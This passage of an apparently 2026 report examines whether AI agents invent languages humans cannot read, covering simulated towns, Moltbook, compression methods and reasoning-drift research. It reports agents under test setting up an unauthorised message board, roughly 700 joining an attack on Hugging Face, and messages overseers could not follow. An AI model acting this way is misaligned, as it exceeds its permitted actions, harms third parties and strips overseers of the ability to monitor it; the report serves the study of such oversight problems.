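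Agents can also form conventions when they are rewarded for agreeing, even if short messages bring no advantage. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, an announcement from City St George's, University of London, describes groups of 24 to 200 agents that met in random pairs. Each agent picked a name from a shared list, and both earned a reward if their names matched. The groups came to agree on names, although each agent remembered only some of its own recent meetings. But the agents only chose among names the researchers had supplied, so the experiment did not test whether they would leave human language.

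### New words without pressure

When nobody asks for a code and nothing rewards shorter messages, the evidence is mostly about individual words. In follow-up experiments reported in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026), agents had to deal with objects that had no distinguishing features. The agents introduced labels for them, and separate populations settled on different labels. English has no ready description for such an object, so a new name fills a gap.

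Agents in long-running simulated towns have also given phrases local meanings. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. But the towns are less controlled than a laboratory game, and agents living together may have their own reasons to be brief or to sound like their neighbours.

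In both cases the agents still wrote English sentences with some unfamiliar words, which is a much smaller change than replacing a sentence with "@D8fB". Small changes can add up, and a log full of local terms could become very hard to read. People also develop local terms at work. Staff in a hospital or an army may speak English with so many abbreviations that a new employee often needs months to learn them.

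In Kouwenhoven's results, Llama 3's labels got longer, which is another reason not to expect strong compression by default. But Llama 3 dates from 2024, and GlossoGen found that only the strongest models of 2026 invented languages. An older model's failure to develop an efficient code is therefore weak evidence about current models.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would give agents ordinary work, plenty of time and no pressure to be brief. For example, a team of agents could run the bookings of a simulated hotel for several months, or maintain a piece of software. Their instructions would not mention how to write messages, and they would have no deadline or token limit.

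Removing all pressure is hard. A model may have learned during training to keep its answers short. The software that runs it may also delete or summarise old messages when the model's context fills up, which favours agents that write less. Researchers would have to provide a context large enough for the whole exchange, or at least record each time the software deleted or summarised messages.

The long duration matters because a convention saves time every time agents use it. In the calculation above, an abbreviation that saved 30 seconds once was worth trying only if the partner was 95% likely to understand. If the agents expect to use it 100 times, and one success is enough to establish it, the threshold falls to 600 / 3,600, or about 17%. Agents that look ahead might therefore develop codes in a long job that they would not develop in a short one. The experiment could show whether language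 models look ahead in this way when they choose their words.

Several groups of teams would do the same work under different conditions:

| Condition | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No limit on length and no postmortems | Whether agents drift with no encouragement |
| Limit on length, no postmortems | Whether pressure alone is enough |
| Postmortems, no limit on length | Whether a chance to agree is enough |
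| No limit, memory cleared every day | Whether drift depends on stored conventions |
| No limit, a person writes some of the messages | Whether people keep the language readable |
| Human team with the same job | How much jargon is normal |

To measure drift, the researchers could give outsiders messages from the first and last weeks and ask what the receiving agent would do next. The outsiders would need the same background documents as the agents, such as the hotel's price list. Otherwise they might mistake a mention of an unfamiliar price for code. The researchers could also replace one agent with a new copy that had not seen the earlier messages. If the team's work suffered and then recovered, the copy had probably been learning the team's conventions.

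The number of teams matters more than the number of messages, because agents in one team copy each other. A million messages from a single team are closer to one observation than to a million. Suppose that none of n independent teams drifts. The highest rate of drift that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 14% for 20 teams and 5% for 60. A company that planned to run thousands of teams would want to test at least 60, but running that many for months with the most capable models would be expensive.

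Even this experiment would cover only agents whose weights stay fixed. Companies also train agents by reinforcement learning, as Facebook did, and a model can pick up odd habits during that training, before customers use it. In *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, Belshaw is uneasy that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seem to have invented an internal language, and quotes the company's review of their behavior during such training. Belshaw's concern is a model's own language, not messages between agents. To test whether training changes those messages, researchers could train some teams together on ordinary work and others with one partner kept fixed. If only the teams that learned together drifted from human language, Facebook's 2017 remedy of keeping one partner fixed would still work.

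## What agents have done in simulated towns, on Moltbook and in a real incident

In 2026, large groups of agents worked or talked together for days at a time. Some ran simulated towns, some posted on the social network Moltbook, and some cooperated during a security test that got out of control. The records show how agents write when nobody has set them a language task, but they are harder to interpret than experiments. Nobody varied one condition at a time, and on Moltbook it is often unclear whether an agent or a person wrote a message.

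### Slang in Emergence World

*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes an experiment in which Emergence, an AI company in New York, put ten agents in each of eight simulated towns for 16 days. Seven of the towns each ran on a different model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Mistral Medium 3.5, and the eighth mixed several. Every town had more than 34 locations, New York's weather and real news, and the agents had over 120 tools. *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post by SmarterArticles, reports that the agents also had a central bank and a reputation system. The town that ran on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day.

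In the Mistral town, one agent began writing "the ledger remembers" to warn the others that their past behaviour would count against them. The others picked it up. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) puts the total at more than 5,000 uses, or about 30 a day for each agent. Fernández de Lis gives nearly 5,000, for a slightly different version of the phrase. Other towns had their own expressions:

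| Expression | Town | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ledger remembers | Mistral | Past behaviour will affect how others judge you | Over 5,000 |
| cold read | Mixed models | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| name-first | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
| clean null | GPT | A verified absence of a signal, treated as evidence | 863 |
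| forge-smith | DeepSeek | An agent that builds tools for others | – |

Most of the new words concern trust and evidence. SmarterArticles points out that agents with trust scores and a reputation to lose have more reason to develop words for trust. Emergence did not ask for new words, but the design of its towns probably influenced which subjects the agents coined words for.

According to Fernández de Lis, the share of messages that the researchers could not understand rose within days to nearly 55% in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek town and stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns for almost the whole experiment. The most repeated phrase came from one of the towns that people could read best, and a reader who sees a phrase thousands of times has plenty of chances to learn it. The harder messages often combined words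 oddly, as in a DeepSeek agent's "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". In that town "demurrage" meant a tax on idle wealth, and "ghosted" is slang for being ignored, but the researchers could not make sense of the whole message.

A message can be impossible to follow without being in code. Baronchelli notes that some of the messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. That jargon may have meant little even to the agents. Emergence's percentages do not separate these cases. To separate them, researchers would have to check whether the agents that received a strange message responded sensibly.

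Tony Thorne, who directs the slang and new language archive at King's College London, read the transcripts and was reminded of *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel full of blended and invented words, and of the Irish comic novelist Flann O'Brien. SmarterArticles quotes him on the "Irish surrealist quality" of the writing, which mixed poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor. Thorne was comparing the transcripts to difficult literature, which a patient reader can get through with notes, rather than to codes.

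SmarterArticles argues that the agents were compressing their messages and had not invented a cipher. Its example is a Claude agent's description of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A reader who knows that "cold hands" are independent reviewers can understand this as a document that became more accurate with each of three reviews. Baronchelli agrees that Emergence has not shown that its agents invented an entirely new language or hid their conversations on purpose. The headlines went further. Fernández de Lis's was about agents inventing a language "to shut humans out", and Euronews' was *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026).

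Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, concluded more cautiously that being able to observe agents is not the same as being able to understand them. Emergence could see the messages in its towns but, in two cases, could not follow about half of them. Nitta's point holds even if the agents were only using slang, because a supervisor who doesn't know the slang can't supervise them.

The percentages may not apply elsewhere. Emergence ran each town only once, so a second Gemini town might have been as readable as the Mistral one. The company had also not released the full transcripts when SmarterArticles reviewed the evidence in late September. Without them, outsiders can't give the same messages to other readers and see how many they understand.

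### Moltbook and the language of 256 primitives

Moltbook, a discussion site resembling Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post, while people watched. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that over 150,000 agents registered within three days. One agent proposed replacing English with a symbolic language built from 256 logical primitives, basic symbols that agents would combine to express everything else.

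The number 256 probably comes from computer storage, because one byte can hold 256 different values. Each primitive could carry at most 8 bits, less than half the 16.6 bits that a token from a list of 100,000 can carry. Even a pair of primitives has only 65,536 combinations, fewer than the 100,000 tokens on the list. If a model used one token for each primitive, it would often need more tokens than it does in English. Agents would also have to describe most things in long, ambiguous combinations, as speakers of Toki Pona do.

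The idea of a private language for agents spread on Moltbook. Li lists it among the stories that made the site famous, along with agents that debated their own consciousness and founded a religion about crustaceans. But agents could welcome a new language in English without ever using it. For the language itself to spread, they would have had to write to each other in it repeatedly and remember what worked. Moltbook was badly suited to this. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of continuing a conversation, and that agents almost never commented back.

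It is also uncertain how much of this came from agents. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent. Kahn (2026) reports in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that a researcher found that two of the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and that the third showed a post that did not exist.

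Li tried to separate people's influence from the agents' own behaviour by looking at when they posted. Moltbook's agents typically wake up at a fixed interval, such as every four hours, and decide whether to write something. Those that people leave alone should therefore post fairly regularly, and those that people prompt should post at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts:

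CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were in between. Li then looked for the origins of six viral phenomena on Moltbook and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that posted irregularly, the site's design had prompted one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

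These results are good grounds for suspicion but do not show who wrote any particular post. If a person tells an agent to propose a new language and then leaves it to post on schedule, the agent will look autonomous. An interruption can also make an agent look human-influenced. If an agent posts exactly every four hours for 20 gaps in a row and then posts nothing for 44 hours, its CoV is about 1.4. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours, so the timing method works only if the calculation allows for that gap.

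Li used the shutdown to test the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's interpretation, though attentive owners would have reconnected their agents sooner whether or not they wrote the posts. A second check did not support the interpretation, as Li found no association between timing and promotional phrases or other signs of human prompting in the posts.

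Even an unprompted post may not show that the agent had a use for a new language. Dhruv Batra, who worked on Facebook's negotiating bots, pointed out to Kahn that models have probably been trained on news coverage of that experiment, and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Their training data also includes a lot of science fiction. A model on a forum for machines may write about secret languages because machines often discuss them in its training data, and other agents then read the post and write similar ones. Moltbook's agents were finished models whose weights no longer changed, so unlike Facebook's bots, they were not being trained towards a more efficient code.

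Some evidence suggests that agents on Moltbook became less inventive when people left them alone. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), based on interviews with people who run Moltbook agents, credits people with keeping the agents' posts novel. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report "communication collapse", in which agents fell into repetitive loops. The paper links this to a proof that a closed group of models loses information about human values as it retrains on its own output. The proof doesn't directly apply to Moltbook, because people kept intervening and the models did not retrain.

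The posts that caused the alarm were in plain English, so nobody had to decipher them. A proposal to abandon English shows that an agent or its owner can describe a machine language, as science fiction writers have, but not that agents have created one.

### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks worked together through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The evidence about their language is much better than the evidence from Moltbook. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI examining the records. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files,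 and could trace most messages to the agent that wrote them. OpenAI removed some details before publication.

An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 started the board with a request for help:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

HELP gives the type of message, PHASEONE identifies the sender and ARV010841 is the software bug in the sender's task. "No consumer" means that no other part of the program used the bug's output, which made the task impossible. The letters "zz" brought the message to the top of the list, because the agents' tool for reading the board sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order. METR suspects that the agent got this idea from an existing entry that happened to start with "zz". Other agents consistently copied the prefix.

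Within hours, agents were beginning their messages with words such as ASK, ANSWER, OFFER or URGENT. They often followed these with the names of the sender and the recipient. The words work like KQML's performatives, except that KQML's designers specified theirs in advance. The system was regular enough for METR to sort much of the board with simple text patterns. Between 7 and 13 July it found about 37,400 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,300 questions and requests, 6,700 results and 3,800 messages that coordinated work.

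The content was mostly English with the small words left out. The board limited the length of each message, so agents had a practical reason to be brief, similar to the pressure GlossoGen created on purpose. Some English words also took on local meanings. For example, a "poisoned" agent had already seen the answer to its task and expected the scoring system to disqualify it.

Other terms were new. The agents' working environments sometimes reset themselves, and an agent called MIFF46393 coined RESETWATCH in a message about one of these resets. Another agent, NEWSIG, later built an automatic system called RESETWATCH to record the time of each reset. A reader who took the term for a general warning would have missed that it now referred to a program.

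Agents treated the ordinary words HOLD and VETO as rules. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the first could replace it. It looked up what others had done before, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The first agent later returned and thanked it. Agents agreed on what a veto was but not on how long to wait for one, and another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan before going ahead.

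### How mailboxes caught on

METR's records show one convention failing and then succeeding. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder named as its mailbox and asked another agent to leave a result there, but no agent ever did. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E found that the main list had become too long and had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. It recognised that this was not the existing convention and decided to introduce a new one, so it named its folder zzINBOX23619E and posted instructions.

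Another agent with the same task left a message there after about five hours and later created its own inbox. A third inbox appeared about eight hours after 23619E's. Within seven minutes, another agent had looked at it and copied the pattern, reasoning that an inbox would be shorter than the main list. METR counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes up to the end of 13 July.

The first mailbox was no harder to understand than the later ones, so the idea alone was not enough to establish the convention. 23619E had told everyone how to use its inbox and had a regular partner to use it with. Once a few inboxes existed, newcomers could learn the convention by looking at one.

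Some of these habits may predate July. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, including during training. The July agents did not have the messages from those earlier boards, but training may have made them quicker to adopt such conventions.

### How much the investigators could read

METR reconstructed the main events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. The investigators could use the transcripts to check what an agent was working on when it sent a message and how the recipient reacted. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action that produced 93 of them.

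Without that context, the messages were difficult to interpret. The investigators first thought PHASEONE was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They never worked out what "eval expected leak" meant, or what one agent meant when it asked another to "bind" a "forge". The agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that looked too short to make sense. METR suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks, and about 95% of them ran on one model. The sender could leave out whatever the recipient already knew, as in Piantadosi and colleagues' argument for ambiguity, but the investigators lacked that knowledge.

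There was also far too much to read, so METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records. The search used about $400,000 of computing and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR tried to check their work by hand but found both the original messages and the analysis hard to follow.

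A company that kept only its agents' messages would be in a worse position than METR. All the messages were text, so a rule that only banned vectors would allow them, but many would fail a rule that an outsider must be able to understand them from the log.

### Copying can spread a word that has no use

The mailboxes solved a problem, and the agents gave that as their reason for using them. It is less clear why "the ledger remembers" spread. The phrase may have spread because a warning about reputations was useful in a town with a reputation system, or because agents repeat what they have just read.

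*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined the usernames agents chose on a wiki that asked every editor for one. Nobody had told them what to choose. They built names from capitalised pieces, as in "Sector61ScoutJan12". The 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces in total, only 256 of them distinct, and 94% of the pieces had appeared in an earlier name.

The study explains this with a simple model. A newcomer builds its name from three pieces. It copies each piece from one of the last thirty names with probability 1 − ε, and invents a new one with probability ε. If "Scout" appears in two out of ten recent names, about two out of ten newcomers will use it. With ε at 6%, the chance that a name contains at least one new piece is

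1 − 0.94³ ≈ 17%

In this model, no piece is better than another, so each becomes common or dies out by chance. The same model describes how parents' choices of first names change over time.

Baronchelli and his colleagues followed newly coined names in 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and Moltbook, and found that most stayed local. But the wiki shows that an expression can become common without saving anyone effort, so 5,000 uses of a phrase are not evidence that agents needed it. Emergence could test whether its agents needed "the ledger remembers" by running its Mistral town again and replacing the phrase with a plain warning each time an agent wrote it. If the agents cooperated just as well and stopped using the phrase, they had probably used it only because it was in fashion.

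## How much a non-human code saves, and what readability costs

An expression can become popular without saving agents any effort, so the case for a machine language depends on measuring how much a code saves. Researchers published several such measurements in 2026, and often reported savings of around 70% of the tokens or more. But most of these figures compare a code with very wordy English. How much of the saving is real depends on whether the researchers also tried terse English, whether they counted the tokens needed to explain the code, and whether models from other makers can use it.

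### BabelTele: dense text without a key

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to shorten texts for other models, whether or not people could read the result, which they call BabelTele. They used a single prompt, which tells the model that its reader is an equally intelligent model. The prompt instructs it to use the densest words from any human language, replace conjunctions and long phrases with symbols or emoji, and keep every detail. A second model then answers questions from the shortened text, without a key. The first model never sees the questions, so it can't keep only the parts needed to answer them.

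In the headline result, BabelTele cut the text to 27.9% of its length and kept 99.5% of its "semantic fidelity". Zhu and colleagues measure fidelity mainly by how many questions the reader answers correctly. At 99.5%, a reader that answered 90 out of 100 questions correctly from the original would answer about 89.6 correctly from the BabelTele version. Details not covered by the questions could be lost without lowering the score.

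The 27.9% is relative to the full original text, and articles and meeting transcripts contain a lot of redundancy. Zhu and colleagues also tested ordinary English summaries. BabelTele preserved more correct answers than summaries did under heavy compression, but the two were close at about half the original length. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 64.8% right using the full conversation, at 2,820 tokens per question. It got 62.5% right with BabelTele, at 1,382 tokens, and 61.1% with a plain summary, at 1,366 tokens. Giving up readability in that test improved accuracy slightly and saved no tokens.

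The saving was also smaller when agents wrote to each other. In a research task for two agents, BabelTele reduced tokens by 39% when both ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 44% when one ran on GPT-5.4. Scores were 96.6% and 99.7% of those without compression. Zhu and colleagues report no English summaries for this test. BabelTele compresses a message that an agent has already written in full, so the receiver has less to read but the sender has extra work.

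BabelTele works between models from different makers, though unevenly. Zhu and colleagues had six models each compress the same passages and answer questions from all six versions. Models reading GPT-5.4's version kept between 96% and 99.5% of their usual accuracy, while those reading Kimi's kept between 74% and 81%. Kimi did no better with its own version than other models did, and DeepSeek did better with GPT-5.4's than with its own. The writer's skill therefore seems to matter more than whether the writer and reader come from the same maker. GPT-5.4 also compressed less than the others in a related test, which probably made its text easier to read.

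The models reading BabelTele also often needed more reasoning to answer. DeepSeek wrote an average of 473 tokens of reasoning per question with the original passages, 773 with GPT-5.4's BabelTele and 2,493 with Kimi's. AI companies usually charge several times as much for a token that a model writes as for one it reads. If writing costs five times as much, the 300 extra tokens DeepSeek wrote with GPT-5.4's version cancel out the saving from reading 1,500 fewer tokens.

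### A code that improves by selection

Communicative Language Symbolism Routing (CLSR), the method in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, puts far more work into a code before using it:

1. A model sees some solved problems and invents a compact notation for solving others like them. It writes the symbols, grammar and rules on a "card". The researchers collect about 100 such cards.
2. The model uses each card to solve a new batch of problems.
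3. Software selects the correct answers that took the fewest tokens. The model studies these and writes improved cards, while the best old cards survive unchanged.
4. After five generations, the model can apply the cards to unfamiliar problems. It chooses one card for an easy problem, and for a harder one it may combine answers from several cards or use them in turn.

The "agents" in CLSR are copies of a model that propose and revise cards. They don't negotiate or divide up a job, so CLSR mostly shortens what a model writes while it reasons. Its savings may not carry over to messages between agents, which have to include information the recipient doesn't already have.

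The researchers did compare CLSR with terser writing. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on general-knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) and mathematics problems (MATH-500):

| Method | MMLU-Pro: correct | Tokens | MATH-500: correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 60.2% | 276 | 87.2% | 878 |
| Reasoning with a length limit | 50.2% | 135 | 78.4% | 423 |
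| Sketch-of-Thought, a prompt for short notes | 58.5% | 118 | 81.3% | 294 |
| CLSR | 60.4% | 96 | 86.8% | 257 |

CLSR used 65% and 71% fewer tokens than full reasoning, but only 19% and 13% fewer than the short English notes of Sketch-of-Thought. Its larger advantage over those notes was in accuracy, which was 5.5 points higher on the mathematics problems. The comparison was uneven, however, because CLSR's cards went through five rounds of selection and the Sketch-of-Thought prompt went through none. The same process might have found a better way to write terse English.

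Qwen3-8B also did well when it wrote short programs in a published language for a computer to run. It solved 88.1% of the MATH-500 problems with 375 tokens per problem, not counting the work of running the programs. That is more tokens than CLSR needed, but any programmer could read the programs.

The paper's lay summary puts the overall saving at three to six times fewer tokens than full reasoning. Some results fall outside this range. On competition mathematics, for example, Llama 3 8B went from 1,705 tokens to 1,035, or 1.6 times fewer.

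These counts leave out the cards, which are 500 to 2,000 tokens long. A server can process a card once and store the result, so a second calculation counts each stored token as a fraction of a written one. By that measure, CLSR used the equivalent of 121 tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 144 for short notes and 331 for full reasoning. If card tokens counted in full, CLSR would use more tokens than full reasoning on these questions, even with the shortest card.

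Cards written by one company's model can work on another's. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 49.8% on MMLU-Pro with 312 tokens when it used cards written by Qwen3-8B, compared with 49.2% with 1,020 tokens of full reasoning. But when Qwen3-8B used cards from the smaller Qwen3-4B, its score on MATH-500 fell from 86.8% to 81.8%. As with BabelTele, the code did not always work well between models from the same maker.

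### Four agents that exchange vectors

LatentMAS, in which agents reason without writing and pass on their whole key-value cache, has the most impressive figures. Zou and colleagues tested it with three sizes of Qwen3 and two of Llama 3 on nine question sets covering mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. In another, specialists in code, mathematics and science each consider the problem, and a fourth agent combines their work.

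In each silent step, the model's last vector passes through a matrix W before it returns as an input. The software calculates W once, without training, so that W_out × W comes as close as possible to W_in, where W_out and W_in are the model's tables of output and input vectors. On three test sets, this correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points. Zou and colleagues found that 40 to 80 silent steps usually worked best.

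On average, LatentMAS used 70.8% fewer tokens than text-based agents in the sequential arrangement and 83.7% fewer in the other, and ran 4 to 4.3 times as fast. The paper's abstract also claims up to 14.6% higher accuracy, but this is the average gain over one model working alone. Compared with agents that did the same jobs in text, the average gain was 2.8% in sequence and 4.6% with specialists. The results for Qwen3-14B on school mathematics problems, in the sequential arrangement, show the difference:

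| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens written | Time for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 83.7% | 1,118 | 536 seconds |
| Four agents using text | 93.8% | 3,324 | 3,729 seconds |
| Four agents using vectors | 95.2% | 644 | 1,952 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from having four agents instead of one. LatentMAS was much faster than the text-based team, but the single agent was faster than both, as it was in most of the tests.

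The token counts include only the text that the last agent writes. A silent step takes about as much computation as writing a token, so three silent agents with 80 steps each would add the equivalent of 240 tokens per problem. Counting these steps would reduce the saving on the school problems from 81% to 73%.

The choice of baseline matters more. Each agent in the text-based team wrote out its full reasoning, and the next agent read all of it. Zou and colleagues did not test agents that sent a short, well-chosen message. The closest test used agents that reasoned silently and passed on only the last 128 tokens of a decoded text. This version did worse than full LatentMAS, but cutting a text to a fixed length is a poor substitute for writing a concise message.

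In another variant, agents running on Qwen3-8B reasoned in words but passed on their caches. They got 90.1% of the school mathematics problems right, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary text-based team, 68.0% of the programming tasks, compared with 69.5%, and 71.2% of the medical questions, compared with 75.0%. So sending vectors did not by itself improve accuracy in these tests. Accuracy improved only when the agents also reasoned in vectors. A company could in principle keep such reasoning inside each agent and still require readable messages, at some loss of performance.

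LatentMAS needs no description of a code, but every agent in the tests ran on a copy of the same model. Zou and colleagues say that agents with differently shaped layers would need a trained adapter. The cache is also large. Qwen3-8B stores 73,728 numbers for each token, so at 16 bits per number, the cache for a 1,000-token text takes up about 147 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for the text itself. Sending a cache that size is manageable between processors in one data centre but slow between two companies' agents on the internet.

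### What the headline figures leave out

| | BabelTele | CLSR | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the largest savings | The full original text | Full written reasoning | Agents that pass on their full reasoning |
| Comparison with terse English | Summaries of documents and memories, but not of agents' messages | Yes, with less effort spent on improving the English | None |
| Cost of setting up the code | The reader needs no key, but often reasons for longer | The cards count in one extra calculation, the search for them does not | No code to explain, but the count omits silent steps |
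| Use across makers | Works, with large differences between authors | Worked when Llama used Qwen's cards | Would need a trained adapter |

The comparisons with terse English suggest that much of the reported saving comes from leaving out unnecessary words, which agents can also do in English. Codes may still be useful, because at the same length BabelTele and CLSR usually preserved somewhat more accuracy than the readable alternative, and a small gain in accuracy can matter more than the tokens saved.

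### When a code pays for itself

Suppose two agents begin each conversation by sending a description of their code. If the description takes D tokens and every later message saves s tokens, the code pays off after

N = D / s

messages. CLSR's cards provide realistic numbers, if each answer counts as one message and a card takes 1,000 tokens. The token counts here come from the run in which the researchers also costed the cards, so they differ slightly from those above.

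| Compared with | Tokens saved per message | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, MATH-500 | 872 − 245 = 627 | 2 |
| Full reasoning, MMLU-Pro | 312 − 93 = 219 | 5 |
| Short notes, MATH-500 | 301 − 245 = 56 | 18 |
| Short notes, MMLU-Pro | 120 − 93 = 27 | 38 |

For a hotel booking that takes six messages, using the code would be worthwhile if the agents would otherwise write long, rambling messages, but not if they would write short ones.

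The formula is generous to the code, because a model takes the whole conversation into account before each reply, including the description. Even when a server has stored the processed description, using it again costs something. If each stored token costs a fraction c of a written one, the description adds cD to every message, and the break-even point becomes

N = D / (s − cD)

With c at 2%, a 1,000-token description adds the equivalent of 20 tokens to each message. The code then needs 28 messages instead of 18 to beat short notes on MATH-500, and 143 instead of 38 on MMLU-Pro. With c at 3%, it never beats them on MMLU-Pro, because the description adds 30 tokens per message and the code saves only 27. Misunderstandings reduce the saving further. If one message in 100 fails and takes 1,000 tokens to correct, that adds an average of 10 tokens per message.

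Finding the code also takes computing time. The search for CLSR's cards took several days on eight graphics processors. If it took three days, that is about 2 million processor-seconds. One of these processors needs roughly 12 milliseconds to write a token, so using 56 fewer tokens per answer than short notes saves about 0.7 seconds. At that rate, the code would make up for the search time after about 3 million answers, or after 280,000 if it replaced full reasoning. A company with a large, steady workload could reach either number, but two agents that meet once would save time only if they used a code that somebody else had already developed.

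### The price of staying in one language

The opposite choice also has a cost, and developers have measured some of it on models' written reasoning. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how the Chinese company first trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding only correct answers in the required format. R1-Zero became good at mathematics and programming, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language:

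language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 50 words of a 1,000-word English text are Chinese, the reward is 0.95. The company reports that this reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance, which it accepted because people prefer reasoning they can read. In its test on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics results stayed about the same and programming results got slightly worse.

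This reward depends only on which language the words belong to, not on whether they make sense. The Facebook bot's "balls have zero to me to me to me" would earn the full reward for English. The small loss in performance that DeepSeek measured therefore comes from avoiding mixed languages, and requiring text that outsiders can follow might reduce performance more.

Other results vary with the method. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that forcing a bilingual model to answer only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.6 points, although mixing languages appeared to hurt on some Chinese exam questions. The restriction was applied only after training, so the model had no chance to learn to work within it. *x1* (2026), a study of a model that can switch languages as it thinks, found that answers with more mixing than before improved slightly more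 than answers with less. The gains were 0.85% and 0.11% on one set of mathematics problems, and there was almost no difference on another. A correlation this small may not mean that mixing helps.

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to reason in Japanese, which it did in every test, even when the questions were in English. On most of the English tests it remained competitive with models that reasoned in English, but it fell behind on several Japanese ones. It scored 85.8% on a test of cultural bias, compared with 97.9% for the model it was based on. Jinnai attributes much of the loss to the training material, which was largely mathematics, programming and logic, so the Japanese language itself may not be the cause.

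As a strange side effect of the training, the model began its reasoning in about 85% of cases with a question about whether it was allowed to solve the problem. The question is readable but wastes tokens. A reward for using a language can thus leave a model with useless habits that a reward for brevity would discourage. Jinnai reports that Magistral and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also use a reward for keeping to one language, so developers evidently consider the drawbacks acceptable.

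*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) comes closer to measuring readability by having another model score how easy the reasoning is to follow. The score fell by 2.1 points when a model was trained only for correct answers, and rose by 1.5 points when it was trained to write reasoning that matched how it reached its answers. Both changes are modest, but the study used existing reasoning tests, and harder new problems may make a model's reasoning less readable.

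### Whether better models must become harder to read

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that they do. They study reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. Their measure of language drift compares the model, π, with the way people write, P:

LD(π) = average over prompts x of D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the model is exactly as likely as people are to write each combination of reasoning and answer. It is large when the model almost never writes things that people often write. Sullivan and Koller prove that training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples limits drift, whereas rewarding only the answer does not. They also prove that for any limit on drift, there is a looser limit that allows a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning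 easy to monitor without giving up some performance on the hardest tasks.

The proof doesn't show how much performance, as they acknowledge. It also uses a definition of drift that includes being right more often than people are. Suppose people asked which of two rooms is cheaper write "Room A" half the time and "Room B" half the time, and A is correct. A model that writes "Room A" 99% of the time has a drift of

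0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ 1.6

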